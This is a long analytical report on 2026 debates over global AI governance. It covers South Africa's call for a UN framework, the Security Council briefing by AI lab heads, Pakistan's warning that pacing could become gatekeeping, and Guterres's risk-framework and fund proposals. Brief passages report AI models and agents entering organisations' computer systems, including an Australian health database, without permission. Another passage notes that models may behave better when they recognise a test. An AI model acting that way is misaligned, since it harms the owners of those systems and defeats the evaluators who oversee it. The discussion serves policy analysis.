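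The evaluation mechanism could go further than the UN's Scientific Panel, which only reviews existing research. Ramaphosa did not describe how it would work, but it might, for example, test a new model on hacking tasks and call for stronger protections if the model completed too many of them. Evaluators do this best when they can examine a model before its release. Chinese companies build the best open-weight models, which a BRICS body could test after their release. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have no duty to give the body early access, and the US government would probably object if they offered it to a group that included China and Russia.

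BRICS has no founding treaty and works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the idea. Its members took years to negotiate an earlier joint institution, the New Development Bank. Ramaphosa also probably spoke too late to change the summit's declaration, which SAnews' report of the speech describes as already adopted. BRICS foreign ministers had said in 2025 that AI governance belonged under the UN, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025), so the Assembly was a natural place to go next.

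### The ambassador's request

Mxolisi Nkosi, South Africa's ambassador to the UN, said in an interview that "a statement should come out of this General Assembly", with countries pledging to develop a framework. He thought AI could have a devastating impact without guardrails, and pointed out that technology companies themselves had called for a slowdown because of "rogue behaviour by AI systems" (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*).

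Nkosi was asking countries to promise to write a framework, which is much easier than agreeing on what it should contain. He did not repeat Ramaphosa's list, perhaps because 193 governments would struggle to agree on anything so specific. He also did not say who would write the framework, by when, or whether it would be binding, so a government could support the statement he described and still delay the framework for years.

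Nkosi was also speaking only in an interview with his own government's news agency, and he may have been describing what South Africa hoped for rather than announcing a text it planned to submit.

### What Lamola told the Assembly

Lamola, speaking in Ramaphosa's place, called for Africa to have a stronger role in shaping AI governance, according to SAnews' *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy* (2026). He also said young Africans were ready to help process critical minerals where they are mined and to work on AI research, linking AI to the wider African argument about raw materials.

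SAnews' account of Lamola's remarks on AI does not include a request for a statement or a framework. ABC Color likewise reports a demand for an African role in setting the rules. Lamola therefore probably did not repeat Nkosi's request, although a news summary could easily have left it out.

Lamola was much more specific about inequality. He directly asked the Assembly to support an International Panel on Inequality, which would give governments independent scientific assessments of the gap between rich and poor. South Africa, Brazil, Norway and Spain all want the panel, and had held an event the day before to gather backing for it and for a future Assembly resolution. None of the reports describes a similar proposal, group of sponsors or adoption plan for the AI framework.

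AI seems to have been a secondary subject in the speech, at least as the government presented it. SAnews published two reports on the speech, and their headlines were about inequality and UN reform. Foreign outlets were more interested in the AI passage. Observador's *África do Sul reivindica para África um papel na definição das regras* (2026), from the Portuguese agency Lusa, put it in the headline.

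### What can the Assembly commit countries to?

"Statement" could mean several things at the UN, and some of them would commit countries to far more than others.

| Form | Who writes it | What it needs to pass | What it would commit countries to |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's statement or summary | The Assembly's president | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ordinary resolution | One or more member states, which then consult the rest | Usually a simple majority, though states pass most without a vote | Nothing in law, but it can give the UN's staff tasks |
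| Political declaration | Usually two ambassadors whom the president appoints to lead the talks | In practice, nearly everyone's consent | A public promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it |
| Negotiating mandate | Member states, as part of a resolution | The same as any other resolution | Nothing in law, but the UN must hold the talks |

A political declaration comes closest to what Nkosi described. World leaders adopted one, the Pact for the Future, in 2024 after talks led by Germany and Namibia. It covers digital cooperation, among other subjects, and countries will review it in 2028, according to SAnews' *Africa needs action, financing to turn Pact for the Future into opportunities* (2026). In an annex, the Global Digital Compact, leaders promised the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Negotiators worked on the Pact for many months, so a comparable declaration on AI could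 hardly have been ready by the end of high-level week.

South Africa could have submitted a resolution more quickly. Under the UN Charter, "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Most other questions need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the number of votes needed can be low. The resolution that started work on the cybercrime convention in 2019 passed with 79 votes in favour, 60 against and 33 abstentions.

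The wording would matter at least as much as the number of votes. States can ignore a resolution that "encourages" them to consider a framework, but if the Assembly "decides" to set up a committee with meeting dates and a reporting deadline, the UN has to arrange and fund the meetings. No country has to attend or accept the result, but those that want a treaty can start writing one.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

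South Africa has helped open treaty talks in this way before. In 2016 it joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Nigeria in leading a resolution to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it that December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The resolution scheduled the conference for 2017 under the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allow decisions by vote, so a single country could not block the treaty text.

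The conference began in March 2017 and by 7 July had adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 countries ratified it. More than 70 have now joined, and South Africa was due to preside over its first review conference in late 2026, according to SAnews' *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism* (2026).

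None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons took part in the talks or joined the treaty. Their absence made agreement quicker, but it also means the treaty has not bound anyone to give up warheads. An AI treaty without the United States and China could be similarly limited.

Unlike nuclear-armed states, which do not sell warheads to countries like South Africa, AI companies want customers there, and this could help South Africa. If 100 countries agreed to buy only AI systems that had passed an independent evaluation, a company in California might submit its models for testing even if its own government had rejected the treaty. This would work only if those countries made up a large enough market and were willing to go without a useful product in the meantime.

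The Assembly has also made a commitment much closer to the one Nkosi wanted, but that commitment failed. Its first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the resolution but could not agree on inspections or on who should disarm first, and the Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952. Ramaphosa (2025), in *Statement by President Cyril Ramaphosa on the occasion of the General Debate*, cited the same resolution and said that the world had still not made significant progress.

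### Why did South Africa want this?

AI became a priority for South African diplomacy quite suddenly. Ramaphosa's 2025 speech to the Assembly does not mention it. SAnews' *South Africa to champion UN reform, multilateralism at General Assembly* (2026) does not include AI among the priorities for the coming session that Lamola gave reporters on 5 August 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Nkosi wanted the whole Assembly to commit to a framework. The companies' warnings were probably a major reason for the change, since both Nkosi and Ramaphosa relied on them.

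South Africa was interested in who benefits from AI before the 2026 Assembly. It chaired the G20 in 2025 and hosted the group's first summit in Africa, where leaders discussed critical minerals, decent work and AI in a single session, according to the South Centre's *Statement submitted to Session Three* (2025). Just before that summit, Lamola complained that South Africa's minerals were leaving the country along with the jobs they could create, TimesLIVE (2025) reported. The inequality panel also grew out of the G20 presidency, which had commissioned a report on inequality from experts led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

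South Africa makes a similar argument for permanent African seats on the Security Council. Lamola said 70% of the Council's resolutions over the past decade concerned conflicts in Africa. If countries should have a say in decisions that affect them, they should have a say in decisions about AI too.

South Africans also have a historical reason to take Assembly resolutions seriously. In 1966 the Assembly condemned apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, as a crime against humanity, and Lamola presented the fall of apartheid as proof of what countries can achieve together. The resolution helped isolate the apartheid government, but South Africa did not hold its first democratic election until 1994, after decades of sanctions and resistance at home. AI rules that took 28 years to have an effect would come far too late.

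Relations with the United States may have been another reason to prefer the Assembly. In September 2025 South Africa was pleading with Washington to reconsider steep import tariffs, according to eNCA's *Ramaphosa addresses UN General Assembly*. The United States then boycotted the Johannesburg G20 summit and said it would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, which it was hosting. France also did not include South Africa among the partner countries it invited to the G7 in June. South Africa keeps its vote in the Assembly even when a host leaves it out of a summit. This motive is an inference, and Nkosi himself cited the risks of AI and the gap between rich and poor countries as the reasons for his request.

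South Africa could probably have found partners if it had wanted to turn the request into a resolution. Singapore suggested a possible UN framework convention and an international AI institution, and the UK wanted global principles and standards, according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*. Türkiye was already calling for a convention.

### What does South Africa regulate at home?

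South Africa had no finished national AI policy when it called for a global framework. The government published a draft in April 2026 that proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, but withdrew it within weeks after journalists found that some of the academic works in its bibliography did not exist. Someone had apparently used AI to help write the draft and had not checked the references.

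*We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026), which takes its title from a quotation, covers the affair and Solly Malatsi, the communications minister. By late September the new draft was slipping to March 2027. The episode is a fairly good argument for human oversight of AI, though South African diplomats presumably wouldn't choose to use it.

Some existing South African law applies to AI. The country's data protection act restricts decisions that are based solely on automated profiling and seriously affect a person, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Courts can also apply ordinary consumer and equality law to AI. But in July the justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, warned that systems trained mostly on foreign data could translate African languages badly and repeat racial bias in legal work, according to SAnews' *Kubayi addresses AI and the Law conference* (2026).

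Critics could reasonably ask why other countries should follow South Africa's lead. Its government can reply that it needs international rules whatever it does at home, because domestic law would not let it inspect a frontier model in California. That answer is fair for model evaluation but weaker for incident reporting. If an AI agent at a Johannesburg hospital gave patients the wrong doses, a global reporting rule would work only if South Africa had an office to receive the report and people who could investigate it.

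## Would slowing the most advanced AI protect developing countries or shut them out?

Pacing means slowing the development of frontier AI so that safeguards can keep up. By late September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown while still working on more advanced models, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The effect on developing countries would depend on who had to slow down. The gap would narrow if the leading companies paused and others were free to catch up, but it could become permanent if the leaders kept what they had and new rules stopped everyone else from reaching the same level.

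### What the Security Council heard

France chaired the Security Council in September and called the meeting on the 23rd. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained that it did so because AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission over the summer, although both companies had promised better security. At the meeting, Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

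The Council had discussed AI before. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. Bengio had already raised the loss of human control at a debate in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* reports that Council members also held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026.

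*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this meeting was nevertheless the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which would make AI a matter of international security.

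Four people briefed the Council. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | Main warnings | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
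| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Humanity could lose control of the future to AI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing warnings about vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Misuse, including for biological weapons, and loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, and ways for states to assess models and check that others keep their promises |
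| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries | Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did, and more open-source AI |

Bengio came closest to asking for a slowdown. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that companies describe themselves as locked in a race, yet have no convincing technical solutions to the dangers they admit. Stanciuc reports that Bengio said the race resulted from the companies' own choices and wanted governments to license frontier AI. Bengio also listed concentrated power among the three main threats, so he shared part of the developing countries' worry.

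Delangue has different interests. Hugging Face hosts open models, so its business would benefit from their wider use, and Nvidia was buying the company. He may still be right about concentration, but these interests are a reason to look for other evidence.

Five of the Council's ten elected members in 2026 were low- or middle-income countries: Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan and Somalia. DR Congo's foreign minister objected to being only a user of other countries' technology. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also warned against both too much regulation and too little.

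### The Call for Control

Two days before the Council met, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wanted:

- companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation
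- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation
- UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds"

None of this is an explicit request to slow down. But Støre said at the launch that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control, according to the Finnish president's release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The first request also needs governments to act, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for its rivals.

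Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed the Call at its launch, including two from Finland. Five represented developing countries, all middle-income: the presidents of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova, and Türkiye's foreign minister. None came from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. A day later, 21 countries backed the Call, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 25 September the number had reached 26, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

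The Call came largely from rich countries. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers" leading a push for global controls. Støre recruited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message and said Carney agreed within ten minutes. Kenya and South Africa may have influenced the wording, which includes a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. But the process looks a lot like the earlier pattern, in which a small group drafts a text and then invites others to sign.

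A presenter asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, what an appeal would change. He said that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research, but he didn't claim that an appeal would change much by itself (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

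### Pakistan's warning

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, stated the opposing worry most directly. He told the Council that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

Dar was not arguing against safety rules. The fullest account of his speech, Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), shows that his first priority was human control at every stage of AI's design, development and use. He said people should decide which capabilities AI develops and how fast. He also wanted military restraint and confidence-building measures between states to keep AI from contributing to an accidental war.

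He objected to a slowdown in which a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held the others back. That would worsen existing divides, he said, and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted states to make those decisions in open forums under the UN, with universal participation. He also praised a new AI organisation that China was setting up, with Pakistan as a founding member.

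Pakistan made part of this case before the companies called for a slowdown. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter‘s oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. In the same speech he called for a ban on applications without meaningful human control.

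### How a safety limit could become a gate

Any rule on pacing needs a threshold, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or its score on a test of hacking skills. The people best qualified to choose one have built or tested the strongest models, and most work for a few companies and government institutes. The Scientific Panel found that most countries cannot assess frontier models at all, so Pakistan would probably have to trust other people's measurements of what is dangerous.

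The leading American companies, and perhaps some Chinese ones, would already have reached or passed a threshold set at the level of today's most advanced models. During a slowdown, they could keep selling their existing models and using them for their own research, while a newcomer waited for permission to build something similar.

A threshold would matter much more to India, which wants its own models, or to a group of middle-sized countries working together, than to most of the poorest countries. Malawi, for example, is not going to train a frontier model soon under any rules. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford University, argues that such a group could probably pool enough computing power to build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come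 from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. If a threshold stopped such a multinational project just before it caught up, Malawi would lose a possible alternative supplier.

Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a capability scale and the best Indian model scores 60. If nobody may go above 100, India can close the gap. If only developers licensed by the American and Chinese governments may go above 70, India can get stuck at 70. Dar's warning applies to the licensing system, but not really to the universal cap.

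There is already some evidence of gatekeeping. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that may be able to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and gave access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. UN Today points out that a private company made this choice without a government mandate or international oversight. The restriction may well have been sensible, since hospitals in Karachi would also be safer if those firms repaired widely used software. But they would be less likely to check a program that only Pakistan's tax office uses.

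Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June the United States used export rules to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers pending a review. Participants in the Brookings discussion described a delay to Fable 5, so the block was apparently temporary. Still, a government had separated users by nationality, citing national security, which is close to what Dar feared. The order barred Germans too, so it did not separate rich countries from poor ones.

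### Why countries below the limit might want it anyway

The main reply is that AI's worst dangers would not stay in the countries that build it. Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "none can contain alone", The News International reports. A disease designed with AI in one country could spread to all the others. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

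Poorer countries may suffer most from such harm because they have fewer security specialists, doctors and spare hospital beds. In 2022 Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency after criminals attacked government computers with ransomware. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with roughly two-thirds of people in the EU. AI caused neither problem, but both suggest that poorer countries would also get help late in an AI-related disaster.

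However, weak defences are also a reason to want access to strong models. Hugging Face used AI to defend itself in July, and Delangue told the Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). If an American company with plenty of experts had this problem, a ministry in Monrovia could easily have it too. A rule that keeps a strong model from both attackers and defenders may help the defenders overall, but not if only the defenders obey it.

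Another reply is that a limit on the most capable models need not restrict ordinary ones. The chatbot for mothers in Kenya and the mathematics tutor in Ghana both worked by text message, and neither needed a frontier model. An advice service for farmers does not need a model that can carry out cyberattacks. A limit on frontier models would make no difference today to most of what AI has so far been shown to do in poor countries.

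Slowing the most advanced AI could affect developing countries later. Today's small, cheap models are good partly because companies learned how to build them from earlier, expensive ones. A one-year pause at the frontier might therefore delay better small models too, perhaps by about a year. That would be a real loss for a clinic with no doctor. The loss would be small compared with a catastrophe, so whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree enormously about that.

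### Lessons from nuclear weapons and chips

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 drew a line much like the one Dar fears. Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counted as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

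The five nuclear powers kept their weapons, and disarmament has gone badly. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish foreign-policy institute FIIA, notes that the United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty on long-range weapons. The other countries immediately gave up the option of having nuclear weapons, and more than half a century later they are still waiting for the five to disarm.

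Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. India had not joined either, but in 2008 the group of countries that controls nuclear exports gave it an exemption that Pakistan has never received. A Pakistani diplomat could reasonably expect whoever controls access to advanced AI to make exceptions for their friends too.

But the treaty probably protected many of the countries it restricted. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Kenya is safer if its neighbours have no nuclear weapons, even though the treaty is unfair to all of them.

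It is harder with AI than with nuclear technology to promise countries the useful part while withholding the dangerous part. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and fuel for an ordinary power station is not enriched enough for a bomb. But the same AI model may help both a student and a terrorist with chemistry.

Chip export controls are a more recent test. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that let 18 allies, none of them developing countries, buy advanced AI chips without a national limit. The rule would have capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 chips each over about two years, with the strictest controls on China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

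Africa had so few AI chips at the time that the cap would hardly have affected ordinary use there, but it could have restricted data centres in India and Malaysia. Both sides were therefore partly right. The cap left most poor countries plenty of room, but the US government set it and chose the list of favoured countries without giving countries such as Kenya or India a vote.

Thresholds also go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* warns that legal stand-ins for danger, such as "frontier AI" or an amount of computing, can stop working and make a rule ineffective or even harmful. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If the 12,000 chips planned for Cassava's African data centres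 worked together at 40% of that speed, they could train a model past the EU's threshold in under a month.

By 2025 the largest models had used more than ten times that amount, so an African model just above the threshold would be far from the frontier. The EU law only imposes duties such as assessing and reducing risks, but a global ban on models above the same threshold would prevent African developers from building such a model.

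### Designs that might meet both concerns

Shared testing has the widest support. Altman and Amodei both asked for common standards, the Call's signatories wanted every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and Ramaphosa had proposed an international evaluation mechanism to BRICS. If Pakistani and Kenyan experts helped test a model, their governments would not have to take a company's or a rival's word that it was dangerous. The experts could also test it in Urdu and Swahili. Companies would worry about theft, but evaluators can test a model without getting a copy of it.

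Guaranteed access is harder to arrange. The Call promises not to widen the gap but includes no mechanism for keeping that promise. Ramaphosa wanted safety rules to come with investment in developing countries' own AI capacity, and Delangue wanted more open-source AI. But nobody could withdraw an open model after release if it turned out to be dangerous, so open release suits models below the threshold better than those above it.

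Uppsala University (2026) warns that countries relying on foreign frontier AI risk "selective withholding" of its best capabilities. Like the Oxford blueprint, it proposes that middle-sized countries build models together. A pacing agreement could allow one such project, under the same safety rules as the leaders. Poorer countries would still need a written right to use the resulting models, since the new suppliers could withhold access just as the current ones can.

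Nuclear policy offers an example of how that right could work. Kazakhstan, which signed the Call, hosts a reserve of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps for member states that follow the safeguards rules and cannot buy fuel normally. A similar reserve for AI might set aside computing time, or keep an approved model on servers in several countries, for governments that lost access through no fault of their own.

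A vote on thresholds would answer Dar's complaint most directly, but the Call's signatories did not propose one. They wanted an institution that could "convene states" after AI crossed a threshold, but did not say who would set the threshold. Dar's demand for universal participation implies a bigger role for other countries, though he did not specify a voting rule. Xinhua reports that Russia's representative told the Council that talks should work by consensus. Consensus would protect small countries from a bad threshold, but it would also let any large country block a good one.

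The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a better rule. If its members cannot reach consensus, they can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Developing countries also got extra time to comply and a fund that helps pay their costs. A similar rule for AI could prevent either the leading powers or the remaining countries from setting a threshold over the other group's objections.

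The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Companies found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, and the United States supported the treaty from the start. In September 2026 the American representative told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

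## What did the UN Secretary-General propose?

In the last months of his second term, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made two main proposals on AI: a shared framework for managing its risks, and a fund to help poorer countries build their capacity. Developing countries had been asking for something like both. But a Secretary-General can only propose, persuade and direct the UN's staff, so the rules and the money have to come from others.

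### Why voluntary pauses would not work

At a press conference on 16 September, six days before the general debate, Guterres spent nearly half of his remarks on AI, according to the UN News report *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (Global Issues, 2026). He named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats.

The Secretary-General said the world could not ignore the companies' warnings, but that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If Anthropic stopped training new models for six months and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose customers and the dangerous model might still arrive on schedule. If both companies promised to stop, neither could easily check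 on the other, because training happens inside private data centres. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones carried on, the US government would probably want the American companies to start again.

Guterres wanted countries to agree on when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards, but he did not ask anyone to pause. He said that slowing down would take "more than good intentions". He did not say who would decide that a system had become too dangerous, the question that most worried Pakistan.

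### His last address to the Assembly

Guterres told the Assembly on 22 September that the countries leading the AI revolution "must share information on emerging safety risks", cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards, according to the Reuters report *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026). He asked all leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk.

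The "conditions" for pacing would presumably include ways to measure what a model can do and to check that a company has stopped training. Without them, a slowdown would have the weaknesses he described six days earlier.

The Secretary-General's requests placed the heaviest duties on the countries with the most advanced AI companies, which seems fair. Developing countries would help create the framework, but would not necessarily take part in the testing or the exchange of warnings. Ghana's government, for example, could still learn about a dangerous flaw long after the United States and China had discussed it.

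Most of what Guterres said about developing countries concerned money and representation. Mahmud (2026) reports in *Guterres Warns World Faces Four Defining Tests of Power* that he wanted faster debt relief, stronger development banks and fairer access to Special Drawing Rights. The IMF creates these reserve assets and distributes them largely according to the size of members' economies, so rich countries get most of them. He also called Africa's lack of a permanent Security Council seat "unjust and indefensible". Debt relief could easily do more for AI in Malawi than a safety framework, because it would free money for electricity and schools.

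Mahmud also writes that Guterres called for "binding" cooperation on AI governance, but that word does not appear in the passages Reuters quotes. Guterres has long wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which he mentioned in the same speech, and Mahmud may have combined the two.

### What would a risk-management framework contain?

A risk-management framework is a set of agreed steps for finding, measuring and reducing dangers. The US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary one for AI in 2023. Organisations that follow it work out where a system could cause harm, measure how serious the harm could be, decide what to do about it, and put someone in charge of the process.

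On 23 November, at Barbados's AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Guterres listed what a multilateral version would include. The table's left column follows his list as allAfrica reports it, and the right column gives illustrations that are not his.

| Part of the framework | What it could mean for one new model |
|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | The developer protects the model's parameters from thieves |
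| Common approaches to testing | Evaluators in Brazil and Britain use the same hacking tests and can compare results |
| Clear safeguards and standards | If the model does too well on those tests, only vetted customers can use it |
| Basic transparency requirements | The developer publishes the results |
| Independent evaluation and oversight | People who do not work for the developer repeat the tests |
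| Support for every country | Kenya gets money and training to test the model in Swahili |

According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the summit, the Secretary-General wanted comparable evaluations, common terms and lessons from serious accidents. He saw no single model for dealing with AI risks and did not want every country to have identical rules. India could therefore keep its own AI law and still share test results with everyone else. That might satisfy S. Jaishankar, who had defended each country's right to choose its own path.

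A framework of this kind is weaker than a treaty, which legally binds the states that ratify it. It is also weaker than a regulator, which has the staff and legal powers to inspect a company, fine it or stop it from selling a product. States could adopt a framework much faster than a treaty, perhaps as an Assembly resolution, but a company could ignore it unless some government wrote it into law.

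Guterres wanted companies to face more than that. On 24 November he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Aviation uses all three tools: a treaty signed in 1944, technical standards set by a UN agency, and national regulators that decide whether a plane may fly.

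Regulators have most of the power in an emergency. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft two days before the United States, where Boeing builds it. A country with a competent regulator that is willing to act can protect its people from a foreign product without the maker's consent. Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted similar power over AI. When asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that the switch should be a condition of sale.

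But grounding a plane removes most of the danger at home, which is less true of giving up an AI model. If Barbados stopped using an American model, an agent running that model in another country could still attack a Barbadian bank. For the framework to work, the countries where the AI companies are based would also have to act.

### Is AI like climate change?

Guterres grouped AI with climate change in both of his September appearances. The comparison supports a demand for an equal voice, because people in poor countries can suffer from something they did little to cause. In his Assembly speech, he noted that many developing countries face severe damage from climate change, though they contributed relatively little to past emissions. Similarly, an AI agent built in California could harm people in Barbados who had little to do with creating it.

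The UN's Scientific Panel on AI resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988 without telling them what policies to adopt. The AI panel works under almost the same restriction. In climate talks, rich countries have also accepted that they should help pay for poorer ones to adapt, and Guterres wanted them to do the same for AI. The 1992 climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all have duties but rich ones have more. Guterres's requests on 22 September divided responsibilities in a similar way.

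The biggest difference is in bargaining power. China and the United States together produce a little under half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so a climate agreement cannot succeed without India, Indonesia, Brazil and many others. Those countries can ask for money or technology in return for cutting emissions. Almost all the companies that build frontier AI are based in China and the United States, which could in principle slow its development without anyone else's help. Developing countries can argue that leaving them out would be unfair, but they have much less to withhold.

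The danger of an AI model also has no unit of measurement comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and governments can estimate emissions from the fuel that people burn. For AI, the amount of computing used in training goes out of date as a measure, and test scores depend on which tests the evaluators choose. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Negotiators could spend years arguing about what they were trying to limit.

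AI is changing too fast for talks on global AI rules to take as long as the climate talks did. Countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, 27 years after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first met.

An equal voice has not been enough to secure results, even in climate talks. Small island states helped get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement, but they could not make larger countries burn less coal. Guterres told the Assembly that the world was nearly certain to miss that goal, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026).

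In the same speech, Guterres also urged AI rivals to manage shared existential risks as the Cold War rivals had done. That comparison suggests a smaller negotiation, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed many of their missile limits in two-way talks, without countries such as Ghana or Bangladesh. A deal between Washington and Beijing may be the most urgent step if frontier AI is mainly like nuclear missiles, but everyone should help write the rules if it is more like climate change. Guterres seems to have wanted both, which is reasonable, but the leading powers could make a deal with each other and never negotiate rules with everyone else.

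AI resembles climate change and also adds to it. The Secretary-General wrote in GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, that in June he had called for major AI companies to disclose their full environmental impact and run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

### The $3 billion fund

In August 2025 Guterres presented the report (A/79/966) that world leaders had requested on "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. "Voluntary" means the money would not come from the dues every UN member has to pay.

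According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he told the Security Council a month later that capacity-building should include training and developing talent, reliable public infrastructure, more diverse data to reduce bias, and fair access to AI tools and computing power. In February 2026 he called for a $3 billion Global Fund, as he recalled in GDN Online.

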